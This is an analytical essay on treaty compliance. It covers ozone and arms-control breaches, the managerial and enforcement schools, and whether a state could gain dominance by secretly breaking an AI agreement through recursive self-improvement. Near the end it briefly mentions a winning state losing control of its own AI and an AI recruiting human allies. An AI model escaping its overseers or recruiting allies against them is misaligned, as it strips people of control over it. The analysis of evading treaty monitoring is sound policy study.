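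Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tons (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tons, close to the 2008–2012 average. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that the region's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tons in 2019, below the roughly 7,000 tons emitted before the rise. The reduction in eastern China accounted for around 60 percent of the global fall since 2014–2017, give or take 30 points. Some producers elsewhere had probably stopped too.

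Montzka and colleagues attributed the drop to enforcement in China and other countries. The timing supports this explanation. The gap between the hemispheres started to narrow around the middle of 2018, soon after the first paper appeared, and emissions were back at their old level before the pandemic slowed the economy. The inspections are weaker evidence, because they found much less production than the atmospheric measurements implied. Most of the producers seem to have stopped without getting caught. They may have feared the new penalties, or lost customers who feared them.

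By the start of 2020, secret production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tons of the gas to the stock in foam in the world's buildings, and that foam will leak it for decades. The 2021 paper estimates that if the fall in emissions lasts, the extra chlorine will stay below 60 parts per trillion, under 2.5 percent of the total from other gases. If production had continued at a rate that kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average, it would have added about 300 parts per trillion by 2100.

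EFCTC, a European trade body for fluorocarbon producers, was less alarmed. It calculated that the extra emissions had added only about 1 percent to the chlorine in the stratosphere, and said that even if they continued at the same level they would not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery. Montzka's team had reported in 2018 that the emissions slowed the decline in chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22 percent. Both figures can be right, because chlorine was declining so slowly that a small addition to the total could offset a large share of the decline. Five years of cheating had done little damage to the ozone layer, but decades of it could have done much more.

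### What the treaty's own reports missed

In all three cases, the damage was slow enough to give the parties time to correct the breach. Russia needed five extra years to comply, and the CFC-11 producers went unreported for about as long, yet the treaty still worked and the ozone layer could still recover. The money from the breaches went mainly to companies, so governments lost little by enforcing the rules. It is harder to tell whether these cases show that gentle handling works, because almost any response would have looked good when the gains were small and the harm was slow.

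CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado that took part in the CFC-11 work, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty. That is hard to reconcile with Russia's record, unless "substantive" means large and concealed. Montzka described the episode as a major test that the treaty appeared to have passed. That seems fair for the response but not for detection, since the treaty's own procedure did not find the breach.

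The figures that governments report each year showed almost no CFC-11 production anywhere. A factory that hides its output from its own government will not appear in them, and a government that knows about such a factory can leave it out. The published evidence does not show that Beijing knew, although it is hard to believe that no local official had noticed a practice that executives called common. Either way, the reported figures gave the Secretariat no reason to ask questions.

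The discovery came from NOAA's air measurements. CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii can detect a factory's output without anyone's permission to enter the country, an advantage inspectors rarely have. But the foam trapped most of the gas, so even the best measurements gave only a wide range for how much the factories had made. Finding the factories required stations downwind of them, which is why scientists could trace the Chinese emissions but did not identify who released the rest.

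## Does cooperative handling work only where cheating pays little?

The ozone parties mostly responded to breaches with patience and money, and most offenders returned to compliance. Scholars disagree about why. Some think governments seldom break treaties on purpose, so help usually works better than punishment. Others think help was enough only because states had so little to gain by cheating. If so, the ozone record is a poor guide to an agreement that a state could gain a great deal by breaking.

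### The managerial school

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case for helping states comply. It argues that deliberate violations are rare because governments negotiate for years, many departments review the terms, and each state ends up with a treaty it can accept. It adds that officials then follow the rules by routine, because deciding each time whether to obey would take effort they would rather spend elsewhere.

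When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguity, lack of capacity or delay. An example of ambiguity is SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to deliberately conceal weapons from each other's monitoring. American crews then covered missile silos while working on them, and lawyers could argue about whether that broke the promise. Capacity matters when a government has to change what its citizens do. Four years after governments signed the ozone treaty, only about half of the members had fully reported their CFC use, and most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to do so. Delay matters because large economic changes take years, so a government can be on its way to compliance and still look like a violator.

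Depending on the cause, the remedy may be a better way to settle disputes over wording, money and technical advice, or more time. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective. Chayes and Chayes prefer what they call jawboning, where the other parties keep asking for an explanation and test each excuse until none is left. The offender must then either comply or openly defy the treaty, and open defiance is uncomfortable even for a powerful state. They also think a treaty can survive some cheating, much as a speed limit survives drivers who go ten miles an hour over it.

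The evidence that states rarely violate treaties is thinner than one would expect from the argument. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general, and they defend the idea that states tend to comply as a useful assumption. Some of the successes they cite also involved threats. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and it stopped importing ivory after the United States hinted at the same. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in "egregious cases", so they are less opposed to punishment than their critics sometimes imply.

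### The enforcement school

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the managerial school its name in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They agreed that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare, but denied that this makes punishment unnecessary, because states choose their treaties and may avoid those that would need heavy enforcement. As an analogy, they imagined a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. The orchestras that had lost 75 percent of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that orchestras that practise less choose easier music.

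To judge a compliance record, we therefore need to know how far the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and his co-authors call the depth of cooperation.

They illustrate the problem with two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each would gain by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from keeping the treaty. If one country cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for some number of periods. With the letters C, T and R now standing for payoffs in a single period, the usual condition for such a treaty to hold is:

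T − C ≤ (C − R) × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here n is the number of punishment periods, and d is the value today of one unit of payoff received a period later. Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95, so the bracket with the powers of d comes to about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for permanent punishment. In their example, two periods are enough to support a 5 percent cut in tariffs. Even permanent punishment with higher tariffs can support a cut of no more than about 37 percent.

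To deter cheating, a punishment must take away at least as much as the cheater gained. That gain may exceed the harm done to others, so a penalty proportionate to the harm can be too small. Deterrence also depends on the other side noticing the breach and carrying out its threat. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that larger punishments usually hurt the punisher more too, which makes the threat less believable. Political leaders may also want weak penalties because they expect to break the rules themselves when an industry at home demands protection.

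### Why the ozone record fits both

Chayes and Chayes can point to the Multilateral Fund and help with reporting as good management. Downs and his co-authors treat the treaty as shallow. They cite research that concluded countries were already prepared to make the cuts, and note that most of the reductions came before ratification. The EPA estimates for the United States support this view. India fits it less well, because it joined only after the fund and the trade bans had changed its position.

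A treaty can also require a lot of its members and still give them little reason to cheat, if someone has found a cheap way to comply, as happened with CFCs.

Russia's late phase-out does not settle the argument either. Barrett says the implied threat of further trade restrictions worked, but Russia got aid at the same time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

Both schools also cite the treaty on oil pollution from tankers as support. Until 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. The new rules required separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes credit a standard that officials could easily check. Downs and his co-authors add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations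 are compatible, because the threat of detention works only if inspectors can find the offending ship.

To tell the schools apart, we would need cases where states had much to gain from cheating and received only help or only threats. We could also follow a single field as its rules became more demanding. The best example from Downs and his co-authors is world trade. Under the old rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. Negotiators then agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers and, at the same time, made retaliation nearly automatic. The enforcement school would predict this, although governments that wanted freer trade may have wanted stronger courts for the same reasons.

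Military treaties should be a harder test for the managerial school, because a state that cheats can threaten its rival's security. But many arms treaties required little. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level, and SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The deeper cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s came while the Soviet system was collapsing. Breaches are more useful evidence, especially those in which a state had something important to gain.

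### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. The convention took effect in 1975 with no provision for inspectors, and the Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians. The Soviet government then expanded a secret weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, so the Soviet Union stood to gain a weapon that its main rival had given up.

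In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had agreed to consult each other about such problems. They could also complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation there. The United States never lodged a formal complaint.

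Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, but Soviet officials kept denying the programme. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to exchange visits, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s without access to Russia's military laboratories.

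Consultation did almost nothing for the first 17 years. A state hiding a large weapons programme could answer questions falsely, and nobody had the right to inspect it. Ambiguity or lack of capacity can hardly explain the cheating, because the ban was clear and the Soviet government was spending money to break it.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could hope to attack the other and then stop the retaliation. It allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside the country might help guide interceptors in a nationwide defence.

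In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. More likely, it was meant to close a gap in their warning of missile attack, and building there was cheaper than in the far north. Some American officials feared it was a step towards a national missile defence.

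Officials from the two sides discussed the radar in private at the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's body for such disputes, and their governments also argued about it at higher levels. In 1989, after six years of dispute, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to tear the radar down. The ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout, and the Reagan administration never seriously pursued withdrawal.

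Chayes and Chayes present Krasnoyarsk as jawboning at its best. The Americans rejected one excuse after another until the Soviet Union had to choose between admitting the breach and defying the treaty. But the United States also made progress on future arms agreements, which Gorbachev wanted, depend on the radar. The political scientist Dai, drawing on the enforcement school, notes that some US–Soviet arms agreements had no formal penalties, but the parties still expected a serious breach to bring punishment. I think this describes Krasnoyarsk well.

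Earlier American tolerance may have made things worse. The Soviet Union had already built radars near Pechora as far as 400 kilometres from the border. The United States did not object, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build even further inland at Krasnoyarsk.

People still draw opposite lessons from such episodes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. A publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences argues that American verification and timely responses have helped stop Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through its breaches. Krasnoyarsk partly supports both views. The United States was slow and patient, and it could wait because one radar without a network of interceptors could not defend the Soviet Union.

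### Iraq and nuclear inspections

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. During the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work. Inspectors checked the declared sites and missed the rest. They uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had imposed much tougher inspections. By then Iraq had come close to building a bomb.

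Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* how Iraq went on hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for several years. Both Saddam Hussein and the United States believed that such weapons would radically shift the balance of power. The outside world learned what Iraq had hidden when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

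Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but it could not convince the United States of this, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq was still obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was mostly protecting himself. The inspectors wanted to see his palaces, where weapons work could have taken place, and to question the office that had concealed the weapons and was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams.

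Iraq's case has little in common with the ozone procedure. Routine inspections failed to find Iraq's weapons programme, and the country disarmed under sanctions and military pressure. In 1993 Chayes and Chayes suggested that Iraq's repeated retreats before the inspectors were another success for persuasion, but the inspectors were working under the threat of force. Even after Iraq had ended the programme, persuasion failed because Iraq would not allow the access that might have proved it had stopped.

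Diplomacy worked better in other nuclear cases, though it was not gentle. In the 1970s the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning plans for plants that would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both depended on the United States for protection, so Washington had unusual influence over them.

### The danger of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to explain why rivals don't agree more often to stop arms races, even though the races are expensive. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which a state could remove by opening its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating can also see where it is weak. A deal has to be open enough to reassure one side without giving it too much of an advantage over the other.

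In their model one state could secretly arm while the other watches. The state that could arm keeps the deal if:

d × [p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k

Here p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and m is the chance that monitoring catches a round that fails. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. G is how much the new weapons would improve the cheater's position compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying to arm, and d again discounts the future. The cheater loses its reward even if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons then become known.

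If each round of arming has a 5 percent chance of success, and we ignore the cost of arming and the discount, monitoring must catch at least 21 percent of failed rounds to deter arming when the weapons are worth five times S. If they are worth ten times S, it must catch about 47 percent.

Better monitoring can therefore make up for a larger temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman say that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would be possible however great the temptation. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gets only what it would have got without a deal, because its rival sees the arming as soon as it begins and responds as it would have done anyway. But the model assumes that little arming can succeed in any one round, which gives the rival a chance to react. The result is much less comforting if one round is enough to win.

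The historical cases support the idea that openness has drawbacks. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. They reached no such agreement on armies and aircraft, because states could quickly mobilize reservists and civilian pilots and factories. Britain did not want inspectors to discover how badly prepared its forces were. During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and SALT I succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missile silos from above.

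The 1987 treaty that eliminated the superpowers' intermediate-range land-based missiles needed a different solution, because those missiles were on mobile launchers that could evade satellites. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final arrangement, which took most of a decade to negotiate, gave inspectors access to selected sites. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

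Downs and his co-authors see the interwar naval treaty as riddled with violations. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. They also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as announced, but Japan started building it only after leaving the treaty system. Coe and Vaynman argue that small excesses mattered little because spies would have noticed a whole extra battleship. I find that more convincing for the 1920s than for the late 1930s, when Japan was free to build what it liked. Before then, countries had tolerated some cheating for more than a decade without losing the treaty's main benefit, as the managerial school would expect.

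### How far has cooperative handling survived high stakes?

The military breaches differed most in how easily the other side could see them.

| | Soviet biological weapons | Krasnoyarsk radar | Iraq's nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain sought** | A weapon that its main rival had given up | Cheaper early warning, and perhaps a step towards a national missile defence | A radical shift in the balance of power |
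| **Time to discovery** | About 4 years to first suspicion and 14 to good evidence | During construction | Roughly 10 years |
| **Time from discovery to outcome** | 13 years from first suspicion to admission | 6 years to admission | 12 years, ending in invasion |
| **What consultation achieved** | False answers, then partial access after 1992 | Admission and demolition, with pressure | Little before the Gulf War, and disarmament under force afterwards |

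Talking worked roughly as the managerial school describes in only one of the three cases, Krasnoyarsk, and the Americans backed it with pressure. They could see the radar from space, the radar could not by itself change the balance of power, and the Soviet Union risked losing a new agreement. In the other two cases, the other parties did not know enough to act, so the treaty's ordinary procedures failed before anyone had to choose between help and punishment.

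Changes of government may have mattered as much as anything the treaties provided. The Soviet admission about the radar came under Gorbachev, and the admission about biological weapons came under Yeltsin. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman later developed this idea, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible. But a state that relies on such events could wait a long time for one.

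Money did help with nuclear weapons in one case. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to dismantle weapons that the successor states had agreed to give up but could not easily afford to destroy. Those governments wanted to comply, so the case was closer to the ozone fund than to Iraq. Help can work even when the stakes are high, if the state's problem is a lack of capacity.

None of these breaches came close to giving the cheater lasting dominance. The United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union had used biological weapons against it, and Iraq never completed its bomb. Although the other side learned of each breach late, it could still respond. We therefore have no example of cooperative handling, or of punishment, dealing with a breach that would have left the rival unable to respond.

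Three cases are also very few, and two involve the same country. People remember them because the breaches became public and caused serious disputes. Undiscovered breaches cannot appear on the list, which makes detection look better than it was. Quiet successes are easy to miss too. Hardly anyone outside arms control has heard of the dispute over American silo covers, which ended with a clearer rule in SALT II.

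## What could a state gain by secretly breaking an AI agreement?

A state that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain money, power over its rivals, or both. The money is easier to estimate.

### How much money is at stake?

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) wrote that the market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion around the time of the ozone treaty, while the stock of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was worth $4 trillion. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a treaty to halt AI development before superintelligence.

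Nvidia's figure is 400 times larger, but it is the value of the company's stock, which is what investors will pay for a claim on all its future profits and can be many times a year's sales. The market figure is only what customers spend in a year. Scher seems to have allowed for this, because he put the difference at "something like one and a half orders of magnitude", or about 30 to 1.

Comparing sales with sales gives a smaller ratio. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to July 2025, just before Scher's talk, was $46.7 billion, or about $187 billion at an annual rate, which is about 19 times his CFC figure of $10 billion. If his figure is in 1987 dollars, the ratio falls to about 7, because American prices have nearly tripled since then. But $10 billion looks high for the chemicals alone, since American companies sold only about $500 million worth a year. If Scher's figure includes products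 made with CFCs, a fair comparison would also include the goods and services that depend on AI chips, which would raise the ratio again.

Even if we knew the exact ratio, we would not know how much a state would gain by cheating. The size of the industry mainly affects how hard companies will lobby against restrictions. A state that cheats in secret cannot collect much of the industry's money. Chinese manufacturers could openly sell foam blown with illegal CFC-11 because it looked like any other foam. But if a company sold an AI model far above an agreed ceiling, its customers would notice.

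A cheating state could use hidden research to run permitted models more cheaply, or use a forbidden model in its own industrial laboratories. Either might be profitable, but the government would risk the whole agreement for a modest share of the market. A secret project makes more sense for a government that wants power over its rivals.

### How could a lead become dominance?

The argument has three steps:

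1. AI systems do enough AI research to speed up the development of their successors.
2. The state that gets there first pulls further ahead, even if it started with a short lead.
3. It uses its better AI for cyber operations, new weapons or faster economic growth until nobody can resist it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises the relevant chapter for an online reading group. Bostrom notes that in some past technological races the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead normally matters little, but if AI began to improve very quickly, a project that entered the fast phase slightly early could be far superior by the time the next one entered it. Bostrom is mainly defending the second step, and his conclusion depends on how fast AI improves. He also thinks that authorities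 would find it hard to trace a small project designed to be secret from the start.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang cover all three steps. They say an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, could give one state a "strategic monopoly". That state could then draw on economic power and superweapons. They present these steps as possibilities. They expect rivals to sabotage a project that seemed likely to succeed, so they do not advise a state to race for the monopoly.

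Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more certain. He wrote in 2024 that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote him in *Against racing to AGI*, a critique of such views. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the best humans in every kind of mental work.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) defends the second step by arguing from history that a lead can become decisive even if AI improves gradually. He calls this at best one argument among many.

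A breakout brings dominance only if all three steps succeed. If each step has an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all three succeed is one in eight.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies publish figures suggesting that the first step has begun. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI.) Code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise from late July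 began when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI later released.

The companies chose these figures themselves, which measure how much work the agents do and what the agents cost. A company can write eight times as much code without its models improving eight times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still treats AI that fully builds its own successors as a future possibility.

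Agents did less well when METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested how much they contributed to a research task. The task was a contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had found 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent took a person about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, starting from a record set in March 2026 with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. The estimate of the cost of human work is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

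Both kinds of evidence could be right if agents mostly make the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit can fill many baskets, but people still have to climb for the rest.

Whether such help is enough depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this with a quantity called algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when researchers need half as much computing to train a model to the same level. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In their baseline model:

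total feedback = a + b × c

Each letter is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent rise in another. The letter a is the direct effect of higher efficiency on how much further improvement researchers make in a year. It is usually below 1, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The letter c is the effect of higher efficiency on the capability of AI models, and b is the effect of more capable models on the yearly improvement. If a + b × c is above 1, progress speeds up without any extra researchers or chips, which the economists call a self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, growth slows and eventually dies out. If a were 0.4, for example, b × c would have to be more than 0.6 for progress to keep speeding up.

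Cunningham and his co-authors then tried to work out whether the industry has crossed this threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They calculated that the total passes 1 if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much coding agents help engineers suggest that each point has so far added about 9 percent. On these numbers, AI progress cannot yet accelerate by itself, but that figure has been rising.

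Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the estimate's calibration is "very loose" and a first draft, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The model fits a secret project well because it holds the number of researchers and chips constant, and a state hiding from inspectors could not easily add either. Cunningham and his co-authors list several shortages that could weaken the feedback, including a lack of chips for experiments. A hidden project would face this shortage early, because it would have only the few chips that inspectors had missed and could have more research ideas than it could test.

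A hidden project also works alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that sharing improvements can let the whole field amplify its own progress even when no single member could. A cheating state could still read everything that others published, and Plan A would require companies to publish a great deal, but there would be fewer new ideas to read if the others had paused.

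### Would the lead grow or shrink?

Suppose two states follow the same path, one half a year behind the other. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's algorithms are than the follower's, assuming that total feedback stays constant and that efficiency initially grows at a rate that would multiply it by 2.7 in a year.

| Total feedback | At the start | One year later | Fifteen months later |
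|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 9 |

The follower is always six months behind. If feedback is weak, that lag matters less and less as progress slows, but if feedback is strong, the leader is soon ahead by a factor of 9 and the gap keeps widening. This is the mathematical core of Bostrom's argument. In reality, feedback would probably weaken at some point as shortages appeared, so the bottom row is not a forecast.

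In an open race, the follower also learns from the leader. AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a reply to KatjaGrace's summary that new technologies usually spread. A small group with an invention improves it more slowly than the rest of the world would, so the group does better by selling or licensing it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

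Christiano's arithmetic is less reassuring about a superpower, because a state with a fifth of the world's output would match everyone else combined if its output grew fourfold while theirs stood still. But a secret project is much smaller than the state that runs it, and its results would have to spread through the economy before the state's output could grow that much. Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world.

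Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add several reasons why a leader may not get far enough ahead:

- A new generation of AI may give its owner no great power over rivals who are only one generation behind. The leader might need to be fifteen generations ahead.
- Catching up is cheaper than leading. A follower can train its own model on the answers of a competitor's, a technique known as distillation, and many of the best models have openly available weights.
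- Spies can steal a model's weights. On a scale with five levels of security, where the fifth would stop the most determined state, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.
- A rival that expects to lose may sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.

These objections are about open races, and some are weaker if the leader is hiding. Nobody can distil a model they cannot query, or steal from or sabotage a project they do not know exists. The 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* suggests that private companies could spread military uses of AI so quickly that the first country to develop them gains little. That objection is also weaker for a secret government project, which would not be selling to anyone.

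Secrecy also puts the cheater at a disadvantage. The hidden project has few chips and few outside users to find its mistakes, while the state's rivals have much more compute and can restart their own work if they discover the project. Under Plan A's assumptions, the cheater would therefore have to stay hidden for more than a decade, unless its research sped up more than the plan predicts.

### Could a better model give a state power over others?

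A government with a powerful new model would still have to put it to use, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think this is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns the method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. The third stage is diffusion, when people adopt the products and gradually change how they work. A state with a secret model has completed only the first stage. Narayanan sees a "big gap between models and products", and a model that does well on tests may still not make a useful product.

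Armed forces may adopt AI faster than private companies do. A Lawfare article cites events in February 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had restricted military use of its models. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Claude at the start of their operations in Iran. The article concludes that the military adopts AI differently from private companies. But the military had already made Claude part of its work, which would not be true of a model known only to a few officials.

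The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Rodriguez on her podcast that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the country whose armed forces learn to use AI. If he is right, secrecy is a serious handicap, because soldiers cannot practise with systems that their government is hiding.

How much secrecy matters depends on which use the state has in mind:

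A state that secretly broke the agreement could use AI to speed up its economic growth, which could eventually pay for a larger army than any other state's. But the AI would have to work in factories, offices and laboratories across the country, which would be very hard to hide for long.

A state might use a secret model to design better weapons, but it would still have to build them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe (2023) on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to gain military dominance from AI quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robots are improving too slowly to mass-produce them quickly. Factories making millions of drones would also be visible.

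**Cyber operations** fit a secret project best because they need the fewest people and the least equipment. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest there because cyber operations take place entirely on computers. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a major effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. Much better AI could change that, though it would also help defenders find and fix their weaknesses.

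To dominate a nuclear power, a state would also have to counter that power's nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might analyse intelligence to find warheads, missiles and submarines, and how fast autonomous weapons might attack them and their command systems. They see this as a reason to fear an AI race, since a country that thought its weapons were vulnerable might fire them early. Such an attack is also the most plausible way for a lead in AI to become decisive. But a secret project could hardly rehearse it, and a state that missed a single submarine could lose several cities, so a government would need extraordinary confidence in an untested system to try.

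*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. In the second case, the world may become more dangerous without any state gaining an advantage over the others.

The United States after 1945 is the only clear modern case of a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon. It had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union did, and it did not dominate the world. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one commenter suggested that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities while continuing to produce bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge amount of territory, much of its army and most of its factories to Germany, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can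 settle that question, but the case shows that a state must be willing to use such an advantage in order to dominate.

Others in the same discussion brought up the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men with better weapons defeated empires of millions. Disease and many local allies also helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit human allies too. The example may be better evidence that a small force can win than that technology alone is enough.

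### How large does the temptation look to a government?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a version of the four payoffs to argue that states do not benefit from racing. They start from the usual prisoner's dilemma, with T at 4, C at 3, R at 2 and S at 0. They lower R to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They lower T to 3 because dominance is doubtful, partly because the winner might lose control of its own AI. The temptation, T minus C, falls from 1 to 0, so a state that expects its rival to comply no longer gains by advancing alone.

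The numbers only rank the outcomes, and a ranking cannot show how much a small chance of a very large gain is worth. Suppose a government values dominance at 40, gives itself a 10 percent chance of achieving it, and expects to end up in an ordinary race if it fails. Its expected payoff from breaking out is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9, compared with 3 for complying. If it values dominance at only 4, the expected payoff from breaking out is 1.3. Doubts about each step of the argument therefore reduce the temptation but may not remove it. People who agree on all the technical evidence can still disagree about whether T exceeds C.

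A government acts on the gain it expects from a breakout, which may be far from the real one. American public statements often assume a large gain. In 2024 a congressional commission on China advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it "imperative" to win the race. President Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins".

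Such statements are weak evidence of what officials think in private, because politicians use talk of a race to win support for spending and AI companies use it to argue against regulation. In a study for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders. They conclude in *AI and International Security* that AI will change the balance of power by affecting deterrence, national resources and the ability of states to understand what is happening around them. OpenAI has an interest in governments taking AI seriously, but this is a much weaker claim than that one country will gain lasting domination.

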